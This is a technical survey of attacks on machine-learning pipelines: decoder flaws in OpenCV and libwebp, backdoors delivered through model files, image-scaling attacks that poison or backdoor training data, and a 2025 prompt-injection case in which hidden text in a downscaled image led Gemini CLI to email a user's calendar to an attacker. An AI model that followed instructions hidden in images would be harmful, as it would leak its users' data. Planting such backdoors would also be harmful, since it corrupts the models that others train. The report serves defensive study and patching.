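### From a crafted image to remote control

Xiao and colleagues, who worked at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 and two American universities, examined three frameworks for building neural networks. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code, Torch more than 590,000 and Caffe more than 127,000. The researchers also counted the packages each framework needed, finding 97 Python modules for TensorFlow, 48 Lua modules for Torch and 137 libraries for Caffe. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the first two came from import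 statements and the third from a Linux tool that lists the compiled libraries a program loads. Still, even Caffe, the smallest of the three, relied on well over a hundred libraries that its own developers had not necessarily written.

The researchers found several dozen flaws, mostly by fuzzing, and 15 of them received CVEs. All 15 were in packages the frameworks used. Eleven were in OpenCV, and the other four were in NumPy (the standard Python library for numerical arrays), a Python module for WAV audio, and the image libraries libjasper and OpenEXR. Twelve could crash or stall a program, two were heap overflows, and one was an integer overflow.

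They described three kinds of harm and demonstrated two of them, a frozen program and a takeover of the machine:

- A NumPy function went into an endless loop when it received an empty list of values. Crafted sound files could trigger this and freeze a popular sample program that classifies city noises.
- A flaw in OpenCV's decoder for BMP images let the decoder write pixel data outside the image's buffer. The researchers thought an attacker could use it to overwrite a classification result, or to make the program skip parts of the model.
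- Another BMP flaw gave an attacker control of the machine. A BMP file can include a palette, which is a list of the colours it uses, and its header gives the number of entries. OpenCV set aside room for 256 colours but trusted the number in the header, so a larger palette ran past the end of the buffer. The researchers used a crafted image to make Caffe's sample image classifier open a remote shell, which lets an outsider type commands on the machine.

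The Maryland group had also reported code execution through OpenCV, but this demonstration went further by using one picture to take control of an ordinary image classifier. OpenCV's developers patched many of the flaws. One patch rejects images before decoding them if their declared width, height or total number of pixels exceeds a limit.

Both papers demonstrated their OpenCV attacks on programs that apply a finished model to new images, not on training jobs. But Caffe used OpenCV to parse images, and a pipeline that decodes training images with the same version has the same flaw. Training is easier to attack in some ways, because it opens millions of files unattended and the attacker doesn't need access to a running service. However, the attacker may not know which version will decode their file, or when.

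Xiao and colleagues listed training data as a separate target. They had noticed that the frameworks and ordinary image viewers sometimes read the same file differently, so an attacker could upload a picture that looks harmless to the people who check the dataset but reaches the model as something else. OpenCV's garbled face shows that such files exist, although the researchers who made it did not train a model on it.

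Xiao's group also found that coverage-guided fuzzers work less well on neural networks than on parsers. A damaged file often sends a parser down a new path, but a neural network does the same sequence of calculations for almost every image. The fuzzer therefore gets little guidance from coverage and can miss simple errors such as a division by zero. Steered fuzzing does not solve this problem, because it changes what counts as a failure but AFL still chooses its inputs by coverage.

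### Backdoors through model files

The third target on Xiao's list was the model file. Many developers start from a model that somebody else has trained, and their software has to parse that file too. *Incubated Machine Learning Exploits* (Hussain, 2024) showed how attackers could use bugs in this parsing to plant backdoors. Hussain, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, presented the work at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024.

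An incubated exploit uses a bug in how software handles its input to deliver or hide a backdoor in a model. In plain poisoning, by contrast, the training process creates the backdoor.

Hussain organised the bugs using language-theoretic security, a theory in which each file format is a language and a program should recognise exactly the files that belong to it. The outline in *Incubated Machine Learning Exploits* (BSides Las Vegas, 2024), taken from an earlier presentation of the same talk, lists six categories of bug with examples. One is input-handling code that does more than it needs to. For example, pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, can run code while a program loads a file, and many models have been shared as pickle files. Another category is validation code scattered among the parsing code. This made it possible to build polyglots, files that are valid in two formats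 at once, from safetensors files. Hugging Face designed safetensors as a safer replacement for pickle.

Two programs can also interpret the same file differently, which security researchers call a parser differential. Trail of Bits found one in the safetensors library during an audit. A parser differential can lead an inspection tool to approve a file as a clean model while the program that runs the model loads a backdoored one from it. OpenCV's garbled face was also the result of a parser differential, with Google Photos as the inspection tool.

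The incubated exploits go through model files, so they don't show that a crafted training image can plant a backdoor. They matter to a training pipeline when it starts from a downloaded model or reloads one that an intruder could have replaced. A developer can reduce the risk by inspecting a model with the same parser that will later load it, so that an attacker can't exploit differences between two parsers.

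### What the later counts can and cannot show

Since 2022, several groups have counted flaws in machine learning software on a much larger scale. Their totals are hard to compare because they examined different software and did not all define a vulnerability the same way.

| Study | Software | Flaws | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | TensorFlow, Caffe, Torch and their dependencies | 15 with CVEs | Their own testing |
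| Shiri Harzevili and colleagues | TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn, pandas, NumPy | 596 | Keyword search of code changes |
| Lai and colleagues | TensorFlow, OpenCV, PyTorch, Caffe, Keras | 3,049 | Keyword search of code changes, plus CVE records |
| Wang and colleagues | 77 projects related to language models | 529 | Public reports, two-thirds from one bug-bounty site |

For *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (2022), Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues searched the descriptions of code changes for words linked to security and read about 4,000 of the changes by hand. Numerical errors made up 31% of the flaws, memory-management errors such as leaks 30%, and buffer errors, which include heap overflows, 15%. Integer overflow was the most common numerical error, with 135 cases. The most common fix, in 30% of cases, was to add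 a missing check.

The researchers then altered TensorFlow's code in more than 3,000 places, for example by deleting a safety check, and ran its tests. No test failed for about 1,200 of these changes, and TensorFlow's security team confirmed that the tests did not cover those cases. This finding is more useful to the library's users than the total of 596, because it means a developer could accidentally remove a check without any test failing.

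Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, used a similar method on a larger scale and sorted 3,049 flaws into seven root causes. The most common, with 950 cases, was poor control of resources such as memory, which covers missing size checks and the use of memory after the program has freed it. Incorrect calculation, including integer overflows, accounted for 418. The other causes included badly coordinated parallel code and unchecked input.

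Many of these are ordinary bugs that a stranger's file could not easily trigger. The search terms included "crash", "overflow" and "validate", which programmers also use for mistakes with no security consequences. The study's examples include a division by zero in Keras, a Python library for neural networks, and a PyTorch job that runs out of memory because its GPUs are unequal. Of the flaws the researchers considered specific to deep learning, 97% came from failing to check an algorithm's settings or a tensor's size, shape or type. The developer's own code usually sets these, so someone who can only supply a picture may control its width and height, but not the batch size or the number of filters in a layer.

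Counts also depend on how carefully a project records its flaws, so they don't directly measure its safety. Lai's group attributed 2,154 flaws to TensorFlow and 217 to PyTorch, which does the same job. TensorFlow has nearly twice as much C and C++ code, but it still has about five times as many recorded flaws per line. Of the five projects, only TensorFlow published its own security advisories. The gap in CVE records was even wider, with 407 for TensorFlow and one for PyTorch.

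Even a count of official records depends on how the search is done. Shiri Harzevili's group found no CVEs for NumPy, although Xiao and colleagues had listed one in 2017. One flaw can also appear several times. *CVE-2016-1516* (2017), an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, gives three other identifiers for the Maryland group's OpenCV bug, two of them from 2026. Anyone who adds up entries from different databases without matching them would count this bug four times.

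Severity ratings also vary. Mariš (2017), in *CVE-2016-1516 opencv*, an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker, describes the same bug as a way to crash programs and rates its severity "low". Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-1516* (2017) rates it 8.8 out of 10, or "high", and warns of possible code execution. Part of the gap may arise because the scoring system reflects what a flaw could allow in general, while a software distributor such as Red Hat may also consider how its customers use the library. A pipeline that continuously decodes strangers' images is closer to the worst case on which the high score is based.

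*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the newest of the large counts, found few flaws in data pipelines, but the way it collected flaws makes this weak evidence that the pipelines are safe. Half of its 529 flaws were in applications that use language models. Data pipelines had nine, of which only four came from poor validation when loading datasets. Training frameworks had 67, many of them memory corruption or poor handling of resources. The researchers chose projects by searching the code-hosting site GitHub for terms such as "LLM", "GPT" and "agent", which would not lead them to an image or video decoder. They also took 348 of the flaws from huntr, a site that pays people for reporting bugs, so the totals partly reflect where bounty hunters looked.

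Tidjon and Khomh (2022) searched more widely and ranked image software higher. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* examined 854 machine learning code repositories and found TensorFlow and OpenCV among those with the most vulnerabilities. Denial of service and buffer overflow were the most common types. These results have the same weakness, since well-known projects attract more scrutiny.

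The counts are therefore better evidence of which mistakes to look for than of how likely an attack on a training pipeline is. Every study that examined native code found faulty size calculations, missing checks and memory errors, and a developer can test for all of them. Estimating the risk to a particular pipeline requires knowing which versions of the decoders it runs, whether strangers' files reach them, and what the decoding process can access.

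Wang's group examined 63,243 language-model services that anyone can reach over the internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. A scan like this works because the services answer requests from anyone and often reveal their version number. It would miss most training machines, which fetch files from the internet but don't need to accept connections from it.

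## Images that change when they are resized

An attacker can also change what a model sees without using any of the bugs counted above. Many image models accept only one size of picture, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so software shrinks larger pictures first. Common shrinking algorithms ignore most of the original pixels. By changing only the pixels that the algorithm uses, an attacker can make a file that shows a sheep at full size and a wolf after shrinking. The file is valid, the decoder reads it correctly, and no program reads or writes outside its own memory, so fixing every memory error in the library would not prevent the attack.

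Researchers call this an image-scaling attack. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described the idea, and Xiao, Chen and colleagues automated it in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) and tried it on commercial services. Qixue Xiao was the lead author of both papers, and of the study showing that a crafted BMP file could take over Caffe's sample image classifier.

### Which pixels the software uses

Software shrinks an image by computing each new pixel from a few original pixels around the matching position. A set of weights called a kernel determines how many of those pixels count, and by how much. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies the closest pixel, so its kernel is 1 pixel wide. Bilinear scaling takes a weighted average of the closest 2 pixels along each axis, and bicubic scaling uses the closest 4.

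The kernel moves across the original in steps equal to the shrink ratio. At a ratio of 4 it moves 4 pixels at a time, and if it is narrower than that, the pixels in between have no effect on the result. For a shrink ratio r and a kernel w pixels wide, the result depends on at most about this share of the original pixels:

min(1, (w/r)²)

The square is there because the software skips pixels both across and down. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) derived this limit in *Adversarial Preprocessing* and traced the attack to it.

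| Algorithm | Kernel width | Share used, 1024 to 256 pixels | Share used, 4096 to 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 in 16 (6.25%) | 0.39% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 4 in 16 (25%) | 1.56% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 16 in 16 (100%) | 6.25% |

Suppose bilinear scaling reduces each 4 by 4 block of pixels to one pixel by averaging the middle four. Every pixel in a block has a brightness of 200, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If an attacker sets the middle four to 0, the resized pixel is black, although the other 12 pixels are still light grey. By changing the middle four pixels in every block, the attacker can choose the whole resized image. At full size, the changes look like a faint, regular pattern of dots.

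The dots are harder to see when they are further apart, and the attacker can space them out by supplying a larger file. In an example from Quiring and colleagues at a scaling ratio of 4, a hidden cat was invisible with a 1-pixel kernel but showed through with a 2-pixel kernel.

The way a library positions the scaling kernel can further reduce the share of pixels used. When the centre of a kernel falls exactly on one pixel, the neighbouring pixels get no weight, so bilinear and bicubic scaling behave like nearest neighbour. In TensorFlow 1.14 this happened at every whole-number ratio, so bicubic scaling from 1024 to 256 pixels used only 1 pixel in 16 instead of all of them. In OpenCV 4.1 it happened at odd whole-number ratios, such as 768 to 256. An attacker who knows the model's input size can choose image dimensions that give one of these ratios.

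### The smallest change that works

The attacker starts with a source image S, which people are meant to see, and a target image T, which the model is meant to see. The task is to find the smallest change Δ to the source that makes the shrunken picture match the target:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The first expression is the sum of the squares of the changes. The second is the largest error at any pixel of the small picture, which must not exceed a tolerance ε. Xiao and colleagues set ε to 1% of the brightness range. Every value in S + Δ must also be between 0 and 255, because an ordinary image file cannot store values outside that range.

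Common libraries shrink an image in one direction and then the other, taking only weighted sums at each step. The whole operation is therefore a matrix multiplication, scale(X) = L·X·R, where L and R are fixed tables of weights. This let the researchers treat each column, and then each row, as a separate small problem for standard optimisation software.

A simpler attack can work without optimisation. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) copied each pixel of a small shark picture into the four pixels of a large sloth photo that bilinear scaling would use to produce it. The shark took up at most 1.4% of the photo's roughly 25 million pixels. Lohn then added a boat to the same photo for a different output size. People saw a sloth, a model that takes 299 by 299 pixels received the shark, and one that takes 224 by 224 received the boat.

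The attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the output size, but nothing about the model. This is the main difference from an adversarial example, a picture with tiny changes that make a model give the wrong answer. In a scaling attack, the model receives a real picture of a shark and correctly labels it a shark, so training it to resist adversarial examples doesn't help.

A black picture is hard to hide in a white one because the dots show. Cropping, blurring or rotating a picture before shrinking it can also spoil the attack, unless the attacker knows exactly what the software does and compensates.

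### Frameworks and cloud services in 2019

Xiao and colleagues wrote an image classification demo for each of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, using a model that takes 224 by 224 pixels. Their attack image, 672 pixels wide and 224 high, showed a sheep but became a wolf when scaled down. The attack worked against the default scaling algorithm in all three frameworks. Only the width had to shrink, by a factor of three, so OpenCV, which did the scaling for Caffe, used one pixel in three. The researchers did not verify the attack for area averaging, which takes a plain average of every pixel in a block, or for Lanczos scaling, which has a wider kernel than bicubic.

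Commercial services don't publish their scaling settings, so the group worked them out. Each of their test pictures hid a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat, and each animal appeared only under one particular combination of size and algorithm. If the service reported a cat, it was using the settings that revealed the cat. Testing 100 sizes, two libraries and three algorithms meant 600 combinations, which at four per picture took 150 pictures and a few minutes. All four services appeared to use OpenCV, three with bilinear scaling and one with bicubic.

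They then hid the same sheep in 935 photos of other things. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent all labelled every photo most confidently as a sheep or a goat. Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. The three Chinese companies confirmed the problem and began fixing it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

These success rates are high for attacks on systems whose workings the attackers could not see. But the services classified pictures with finished models and returned the results, which made it easy to test one setting after another. Outsiders usually cannot query a training pipeline, so an attacker would have to guess its settings. This is often possible because many developers use the same open-source tools and the same few input sizes. Xiao's group thought that someone could use the attack to poison a public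 dataset, but had no evidence that anyone had.

### Hiding poisoned images from reviewers

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, tested how well the attack hides poisoning from people who check a training set. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and enlarged the pictures from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels so that the software would have to shrink them again.

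They began with a backdoor triggered by a black square in the corner of a picture. When they added the square to 5% of the training pictures and changed those pictures' labels to a class of their choice, the model put almost every test picture with a square into that class. The backdoor worked equally well when the square appeared only after the pictures were shrunk. At full size, a patch of odd noise remained in the corner, which a quick check would probably miss, though a careful one might catch it.

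The other attack does not change the labels. To make a model mistake one particular dog for a cat, the attacker blends a copy of the dog, at 30% strength, into many pictures of cats. A reviewer can normally see the dog, but the scaling attack turned it into a weak noise pattern across the whole picture, which the researchers could not notice even on close inspection. Hiding the dog reduced the attack's success rate only slightly.

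The test conditions favoured the attacker. The shrink ratio was exactly 8, at which TensorFlow used only one pixel in 64. Few real photos have dimensions that give this ratio, although an attacker can produce images that do. Quiring and Rieck also assumed an insider who knew the scaling settings. They poisoned 5% of the training set, or 2,000 images, far more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, though they did not try to minimise the number.

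Whether the trick fools a reviewer depends largely on which copy the reviewer looks at. img2dataset normally stores only its own 256-pixel copies, so anyone who browses the archive sees the hidden picture. Resizing those copies from 256 to 224 pixels later gives an attacker almost no opportunity to hide a picture, because the ratio is only 1.14. In the 2020 analysis of the cause, a hidden picture was already visible in the larger image at a ratio of 1.3. The trick works on a reviewer who follows the dataset's links and looks at the full-size originals. It also works if the pipeline keeps the original files and shrinks them only when training begins.

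### Using every pixel

The simplest defence is to choose a resizing algorithm that uses every pixel, such as area averaging, which gives each pixel in a block the same weight. In the 4 by 4 example, setting four pixels to 0 lowers the average from 200 to 150, so the attacker gets a slightly darker grey instead of black. To get black, they would have to blacken the whole block, which people would see.

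Antialiasing has a similar effect. It widens the kernel in proportion to the shrink ratio so that no pixel is skipped, though pixels near the kernel's centre still have more weight. Photographers and programmers already used it to prevent ugly patterns in shrunken images.

Quiring and colleagues tested these defences on photos from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and asked 36 people what they could see in the attack images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, people missed most of the hidden pictures when the shrink ratio was above 5. With Pillow, which widened its kernel for bilinear and bicubic scaling, they always noticed them.

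The researchers then designed new attacks against the defences:

- Against Pillow, they tried concentrating the changes in a few pixels. This failed on all 120 images with bilinear scaling. With bicubic scaling it produced the target once in 120 tries, and that image had obviously been altered.
- Against area averaging, they could always produce the target, but only by ruining the source. One version typically had to change about half of the pixels, and never fewer than 28%. Choosing a source that already resembled the target did not help enough.

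Averaging weakens the attacker's pixels but doesn't remove them, and the leftover noise sometimes made the model misclassify the picture. For cases where that matters, Quiring's group built a filter that runs before the image is shrunk. It replaces each pixel that the shrinking algorithm will use with the median of nearby pixels that the algorithm will ignore. With the filter, the model gave its original answer for at least 99.6% of the attack images, but its answer also changed for up to about 1% of normal images. An attacker had to alter around 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood to get past the filter, and the changes were already easy to see at 20%.

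Lohn measured how much antialiasing reduces accuracy. He hid 1,000 ImageNet photos inside 1,000 others, shrank the combined images with TensorFlow and passed them to Inception, an image classifier. The table shows how often Inception's top prediction was correct.

| Images | Label counted as correct | Default scaling | With antialiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | The photo | 86.9% | 85.0% |
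| Attacked | The full-size photo | 0.2% | 82.1% |
| Attacked | The hidden photo | 86.6% | 0.3% |

Antialiasing stopped the attack but lowered Inception's accuracy on ordinary photos by about two percentage points, probably because it blurs them slightly. Inception had already been trained on images that were not antialiased, so a developer who also antialiases the training images might lose less accuracy.

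It is harder to judge how much these defenses slow a pipeline. Lohn warned that antialiasing can be orders of magnitude slower for large images, while Quiring's group found their filters almost ten times faster than running a picture through VGG19, a large classifier of the time, and considered the delay negligible. Both can be true, because a slow resize matters little if the model is slower still, but it could matter in a fast training run, which may already be waiting for images to be decoded.

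### Library defaults

Most developers never choose a scaling algorithm, so whether they are exposed depends on the library's default. Quiring's group read the source code of three libraries to find the kernel widths. In the table, r is the shrink ratio, and an algorithm whose kernel width grows with r uses every pixel.

| Library version | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic | Area | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
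| OpenCV 4.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | r | Bilinear |
| TensorFlow 1.14 | 1 | 2 | 4 | r | Bilinear |
| Pillow 6.0 | 1 | 2r | 4r | r | Nearest |

OpenCV and TensorFlow were therefore vulnerable by default. Pillow was vulnerable when a program called it directly without naming an algorithm, but PyTorch used Pillow's bilinear scaling and so was much safer. Lohn agreed that OpenCV and TensorFlow were vulnerable, and added that scikit-image, another Python image library, had antialiasing on by default. He also noted that some developers used a version of torchvision, PyTorch's image package, that replaced Pillow with OpenCV for speed and so had OpenCV's weakness. He thought Pillow resisted the attack because it shrinks a picture in several stages, but Quiring's group found a single wide kernel in the code.

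These were the defaults in 2019 and 2020. Maintainers can change them in any release, so they may no longer hold, and two versions of the same library may behave differently. It is safer to name the resizing algorithm in the code and to turn on antialiasing where the library offers it.

A developer can also test the installed version with a method Lohn used to draw the kernels. The test shrinks a black picture with one white pixel, then repeats this with the pixel in other positions. At a ratio of 4, area averaging turns the pixel into a faint grey of about 16 out of 255 wherever it is, while nearest neighbour loses it in 15 positions out of 16. Users of img2dataset need to know which OpenCV algorithm it uses.

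### Finding altered images in a dataset

A safe resizing algorithm stops the attack but doesn't reveal that anyone tried it. Dataset publishers, and anyone checking whether a supplier has tampered with a dataset, need a way to find the altered files.

Xiao and colleagues suggested detecting attack images by shrinking each picture, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original. This slightly blurs an ordinary picture but turns an attack image into a different picture. They compared how many pixels had each brightness value in the two versions. On a scale where 1 means identical, an ordinary sheep photo scored 0.96 and a sheep photo that hid a wolf scored 0.50.

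This check fails when the attacker changes only a small part of the picture. Quiring and Rieck found that it could not reliably detect their hidden black squares, because the rest of the picture came back unchanged. It caught 94.5% of the faint dogs, with 1% false alarms. But when they adjusted the hidden picture's brightness values to resemble the source's, the check caught far fewer attacks.

Other detectors look for the regular spacing of the dots. A Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, turns a repeating pattern into sharp peaks, and Lohn showed that an attack image that looked normal had obvious peaks. *Decamouflage* (2020) proposed a detector that flags any picture with more than one peak. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) found that this method did no better than guessing, since ordinary photos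 can have peaks too. The 2023 detectors look only where an attack would put its peaks, which the defender can calculate exactly from the picture's size before and after shrinking.

The researchers tested the methods on equal numbers of attacked and ordinary images, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Whole picture replaced | Small trigger only |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks in the expected places | 99.9% | 89.8% |
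| Comparing small patches with a repaired copy | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| Shrinking, enlarging and comparing | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Counting peaks anywhere | 50.0% | 50.0% |

An attacker who knew about the detectors could get past the search for peaks. The methods that compare pixels were harder to evade, so the researchers recommend using both kinds.

The 89.8% averages the score on attacked images with the score on ordinary ones. Since the method was right about nearly 99% of the ordinary images, it must have caught only about 81% of the attacks. False alarms also add up in a large dataset. Suppose an attacker has planted triggers in 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, a share they could get by buying expired domains for $60 a year. A scan would flag about 33,000 of those images, along with roughly 4 million ordinary ones. Discarding every flagged image would remove only 1% of the data,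 much less than enforcing hashes does. But fewer than one in a hundred flagged images would be an attack, so the scan alone could not show that anyone had tampered with the dataset.

### AI products in 2025

Many newer models accept pictures of different sizes, but the software around them often still shrinks large uploads. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that this still allows attacks. The company hid text in its images instead of a second picture. A language model that reads pictures may treat text inside one as an instruction, and supplying such text is called prompt injection.

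Trail of Bits' main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, connected to Zapier, a service that links apps. A user uploaded an innocent-looking picture. When it was shrunk, instructions appeared in it that made the assistant email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker. The theft depended on the default Zapier configuration, which approved every action without asking the user. The hidden text also reached the model in Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another AI assistant. In Vertex AI Studio, the user saw the full-size picture while the model received the small one.

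The company identified each product's downscaling algorithm by sending test images with checkerboards, circles and slanted edges and examining the distortions in the resized versions. It then hid the text in dark areas of a picture. Bicubic scaling turned the background there red and left the letters black.

Trail of Bits reported no success rates, and it tested products in use, not training pipelines. It found vulnerable scaling in several products from one of the largest AI companies, five years after researchers had published the cause and working defences. The abstract of the Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) extends the idea to audio conversion and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

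Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If developers have to shrink them, it recommends showing users the version that the model receives. In either case, it recommends requiring the user's approval before a model takes a sensitive action. A training pipeline can't easily avoid shrinking pictures, since camera photos have far more than the 50,000 or so pixels that a 224 by 224 model accepts. But its reviewers and filters can check the shrunken copies that the model will train on.

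## The libwebp flaw of 2023 and image files used as weapons

The image attacks described so far were researchers' demonstrations, but in early September 2023 the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, found one in real use. Somebody had sent crafted images to the iPhone of an employee of a civil society organisation based in Washington, DC, and the phone processed them without its owner tapping anything. The Citizen Lab attributed the exploit to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company. The flaw was in the code for WebP, a compressed image format common on the web. Chrome, Pillow and OpenCV use the same code, in a library called libwebp.

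### The first week

Apple's security engineers and the Citizen Lab reported the flaw to Google, which maintains libwebp, on 6 September, according to SecurityWeek. The rest of the timeline comes from *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025), written by a member of Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown software flaws. Apple updated its phones on 7 September, and libwebp's developers added a first patch to their public code the same day. A Chrome update followed on 11 or 12 September (accounts differ). Apple and Google both warned that attackers were already using the flaw.

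The warning took longer to reach everyone else, partly because of how the companies numbered the flaw. Apple listed it as CVE-2023-41064, a flaw in its own image software. Google listed it as CVE-2023-4863, a flaw in Chrome, so the developer of a non-browser program that decoded WebP images could easily have ignored it. According to Tenable, a security company, Google later changed the entry to name libwebp as well. In the meantime, the library had received its own number, CVE-2023-5129, which the issuer then withdrew as a duplicate. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) keeps withdrawn numbers but leaves them out of its search results, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-5129*. Some advisories for Python packages still use the withdrawn number.

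### A table written before its check

The flaw was in libwebp's code for the lossless form of WebP, which restores every pixel exactly. This form saves space by giving common values short codes and rare values long ones, a method called Huffman coding. In a picture with four colours, the most common might get the code 0, the next 10, and the other two 110 and 111. No code is the beginning of another, so the decoder can always find where one ends. The file stores only the lengths of the codes (1, 2, 3 and 3), because a fixed rule turns the lengths back into codes.

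Reading codes one bit at a time is slow, so libwebp builds a lookup table from the code lengths. It uses the next eight bits of the file to pick one of 256 entries. In the four-colour picture, half of these entries hold the most common colour, because half of all eight-bit patterns begin with 0. Codes can be up to 15 bits long. For those longer than eight bits, the entry points to a smaller second-level table, where libwebp looks up the remaining bits.

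The decoder has to reserve memory for these tables before it fills them. A properly formed set of codes accounts for every possible pattern of bits exactly once, which gives a simple test:

sum of 2^(−length) over all the codes = 1

The lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 pass the test, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The lengths 1, 3, 3 and 3 fail because their fractions add up to only 7/8, which leaves some bit patterns without a meaning. For sets that pass, the largest possible table can be calculated. With 40 different values, it has 410 entries. Libwebp's developers had calculated these maximums in advance and reserved a single buffer for a group of five tables.

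An attacker can write a file whose lengths fail the test. Libwebp checked the lengths only after it had written the table, so a malformed set could make it write entries beyond the calculated maximum and past the end of the buffer. The check rejected the image a few lines of code later, after the neighbouring memory had been corrupted. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, an analysis by former Project Zero leader Ben Hawkes, reports malformed inputs that wrote as far as 400 bytes past the end.

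The mistake was the late check. The withdrawn CVE entry instead attributes the flaw to the precomputed sizes, which supposedly left out the second-level tables, but this seems to be wrong. Hawkes went through every valid set of lengths for the 40-value table and found none that needed more than 410 entries, and Beer also concluded that the sizes were correct for valid tables.

The patched library runs the table-building code once without writing anything, to count the entries, and malformed sets of lengths fail at this stage. Hawkes first thought the patch was meant to enlarge the buffer when necessary, and thought it worked "almost by accident". He searched for a valid set of lengths that would still cause an overflow and found none.

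### Why years of fuzzing missed it

A C library that reads a binary format is an ideal target for fuzzing, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing libwebp long before 2023. Its coverage records showed that the fuzzer exercised the lossless decoder extensively, but they only show which lines of code ran. The table-building code runs on almost any lossless image and overflows on almost none.

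To cause an overflow, a file has to fill nearly all of the shared buffer with correct tables of the largest possible size and then supply a particular kind of malformed table. If one bit is wrong, the decoder safely rejects the file. A file that almost causes the overflow runs much the same code as one that comes nowhere near it, so a coverage-guided fuzzer cannot detect progress toward the overflow.

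After the patch, Google released a new fuzzer aimed at the Huffman code. Hawkes ran it for a while on the vulnerable version, and it did not find the bug. He saw no remedy as easy as the one for an earlier flaw in the font library FreeType, which attackers had also exploited before anyone reported it. Fuzzers missed the FreeType flaw because the test programs did not call the library the way real applications do, and better test programs would have caught it. Hawkes suspected that whoever found the WebP flaw did so by reading the code. Even with the patch to guide him and a lot of help from another researcher, he needed about three working days to produce a file that triggered the flaw.

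So a long record of clean fuzzing is only modest evidence that a decoder is safe. It is good evidence against shallow bugs.

### Copies inside Python packages

Python developers usually install Pillow as a wheel, a precompiled package that includes C libraries such as libwebp. A single wheel works on many versions of Linux. But updating the operating system's libwebp doesn't fix the copy in the wheel, which is the one Pillow uses.

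The repair for Python users was a new wheel of each package, with libwebp 1.3.2 inside.

| Package | First repaired version | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 10.0.1 | 15 September 2023 |
| imagecodecs | 2023.9.18 | 18 September 2023, going by the version number |
| opencv-python | 4.8.1.78 | By 29 September 2023 |
| pywebp | 0.3.0 | By 6 October 2023 |

The first date comes from Pillow's *10.0.1* release notes (2023). The others come from the advisories *Bundled libwebp in imagecodecs vulnerable* (GitLab), *PYSEC-2023-183* (OSV, 2023) for OpenCV, and *GMS-2023-3297* (GitLab, 2023) for pywebp. Pillow's maintainers took eight days from the first public patch, and OpenCV's took up to 22. Hawkes published his analysis on 21 September with working code for a file that crashes the old library, so anyone could trigger the flaw about a week before the OpenCV advisory appeared.

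Less popular packages fared worse. The security company Safety kept a list of affected Python packages, *Libwebp* (2023). At its last update, on 14 November 2023, the list had 21 repaired packages and ten unrepaired ones. The repaired ones included rasterio, which reads satellite images, and decord, which reads video for machine learning. The unrepaired ones included pycolmap, which reconstructs 3D scenes from photos and had about 12,800 downloads a month, compared with 59 million for Pillow.

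Sources disagree about which OpenCV users were exposed. OSV's advisory covers every opencv-python wheel before 4.8.1.78, while Safety's *PyPi* (2023), an entry for a variant without display functions, limits the flaw to the macOS wheels. If Safety is right, a Linux cluster that used OpenCV's standard wheels was not exposed through them. Safety's account is somewhat more convincing because it links to OpenCV's release notes, but a team can also check its own files. Safety suggests searching the compiled library for VP8LHuffmanTablesAllocate, a function the patch added. This works only if the people who built the library left the function names in.

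### One container image, several copies

Teams often run training jobs in containers. A container image bundles parts of an operating system, a Python installation and all the packages a program needs, so it can easily hold several copies of libwebp.

The maintainers of Synapse, a chat server for the Matrix network, released a new container image built on a newer version of Debian on 15 September 2023, according to the notes for Synapse (2023). They told anyone not using containers to update libwebp on their own system. Three days later they released another version because they had realised that Pillow's wheels contained a separate copy of libwebp. Pillow was what needed updating, whether or not the server ran in a container. Administrators who had followed only the first advice were still decoding images with the flawed code.

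A container image used for training can hold several vulnerable copies of libwebp. Suppose a team starts from the public Python 3.11.1 image, in which a scan by the security company Snyk found a vulnerable libwebp among the operating system's packages. The team then installs older wheels of Pillow, imagecodecs and OpenCV, which bundle their own copies, and compiles a small image tool with libwebp built in.

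| Copy of libwebp | What replaces it | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system package | A system update | A scan of system packages |
| Inside Pillow | Pillow 10.0.1 | A scan of Python packages, once an advisory exists |
| Inside imagecodecs | imagecodecs 2023.9.18 | A scan of Python packages, once an advisory exists |
| Inside OpenCV, if that wheel has one | opencv-python 4.8.1.78 | A scan of Python packages, once an advisory exists |
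| Inside the team's own tool | Compiling it again | Neither scan |

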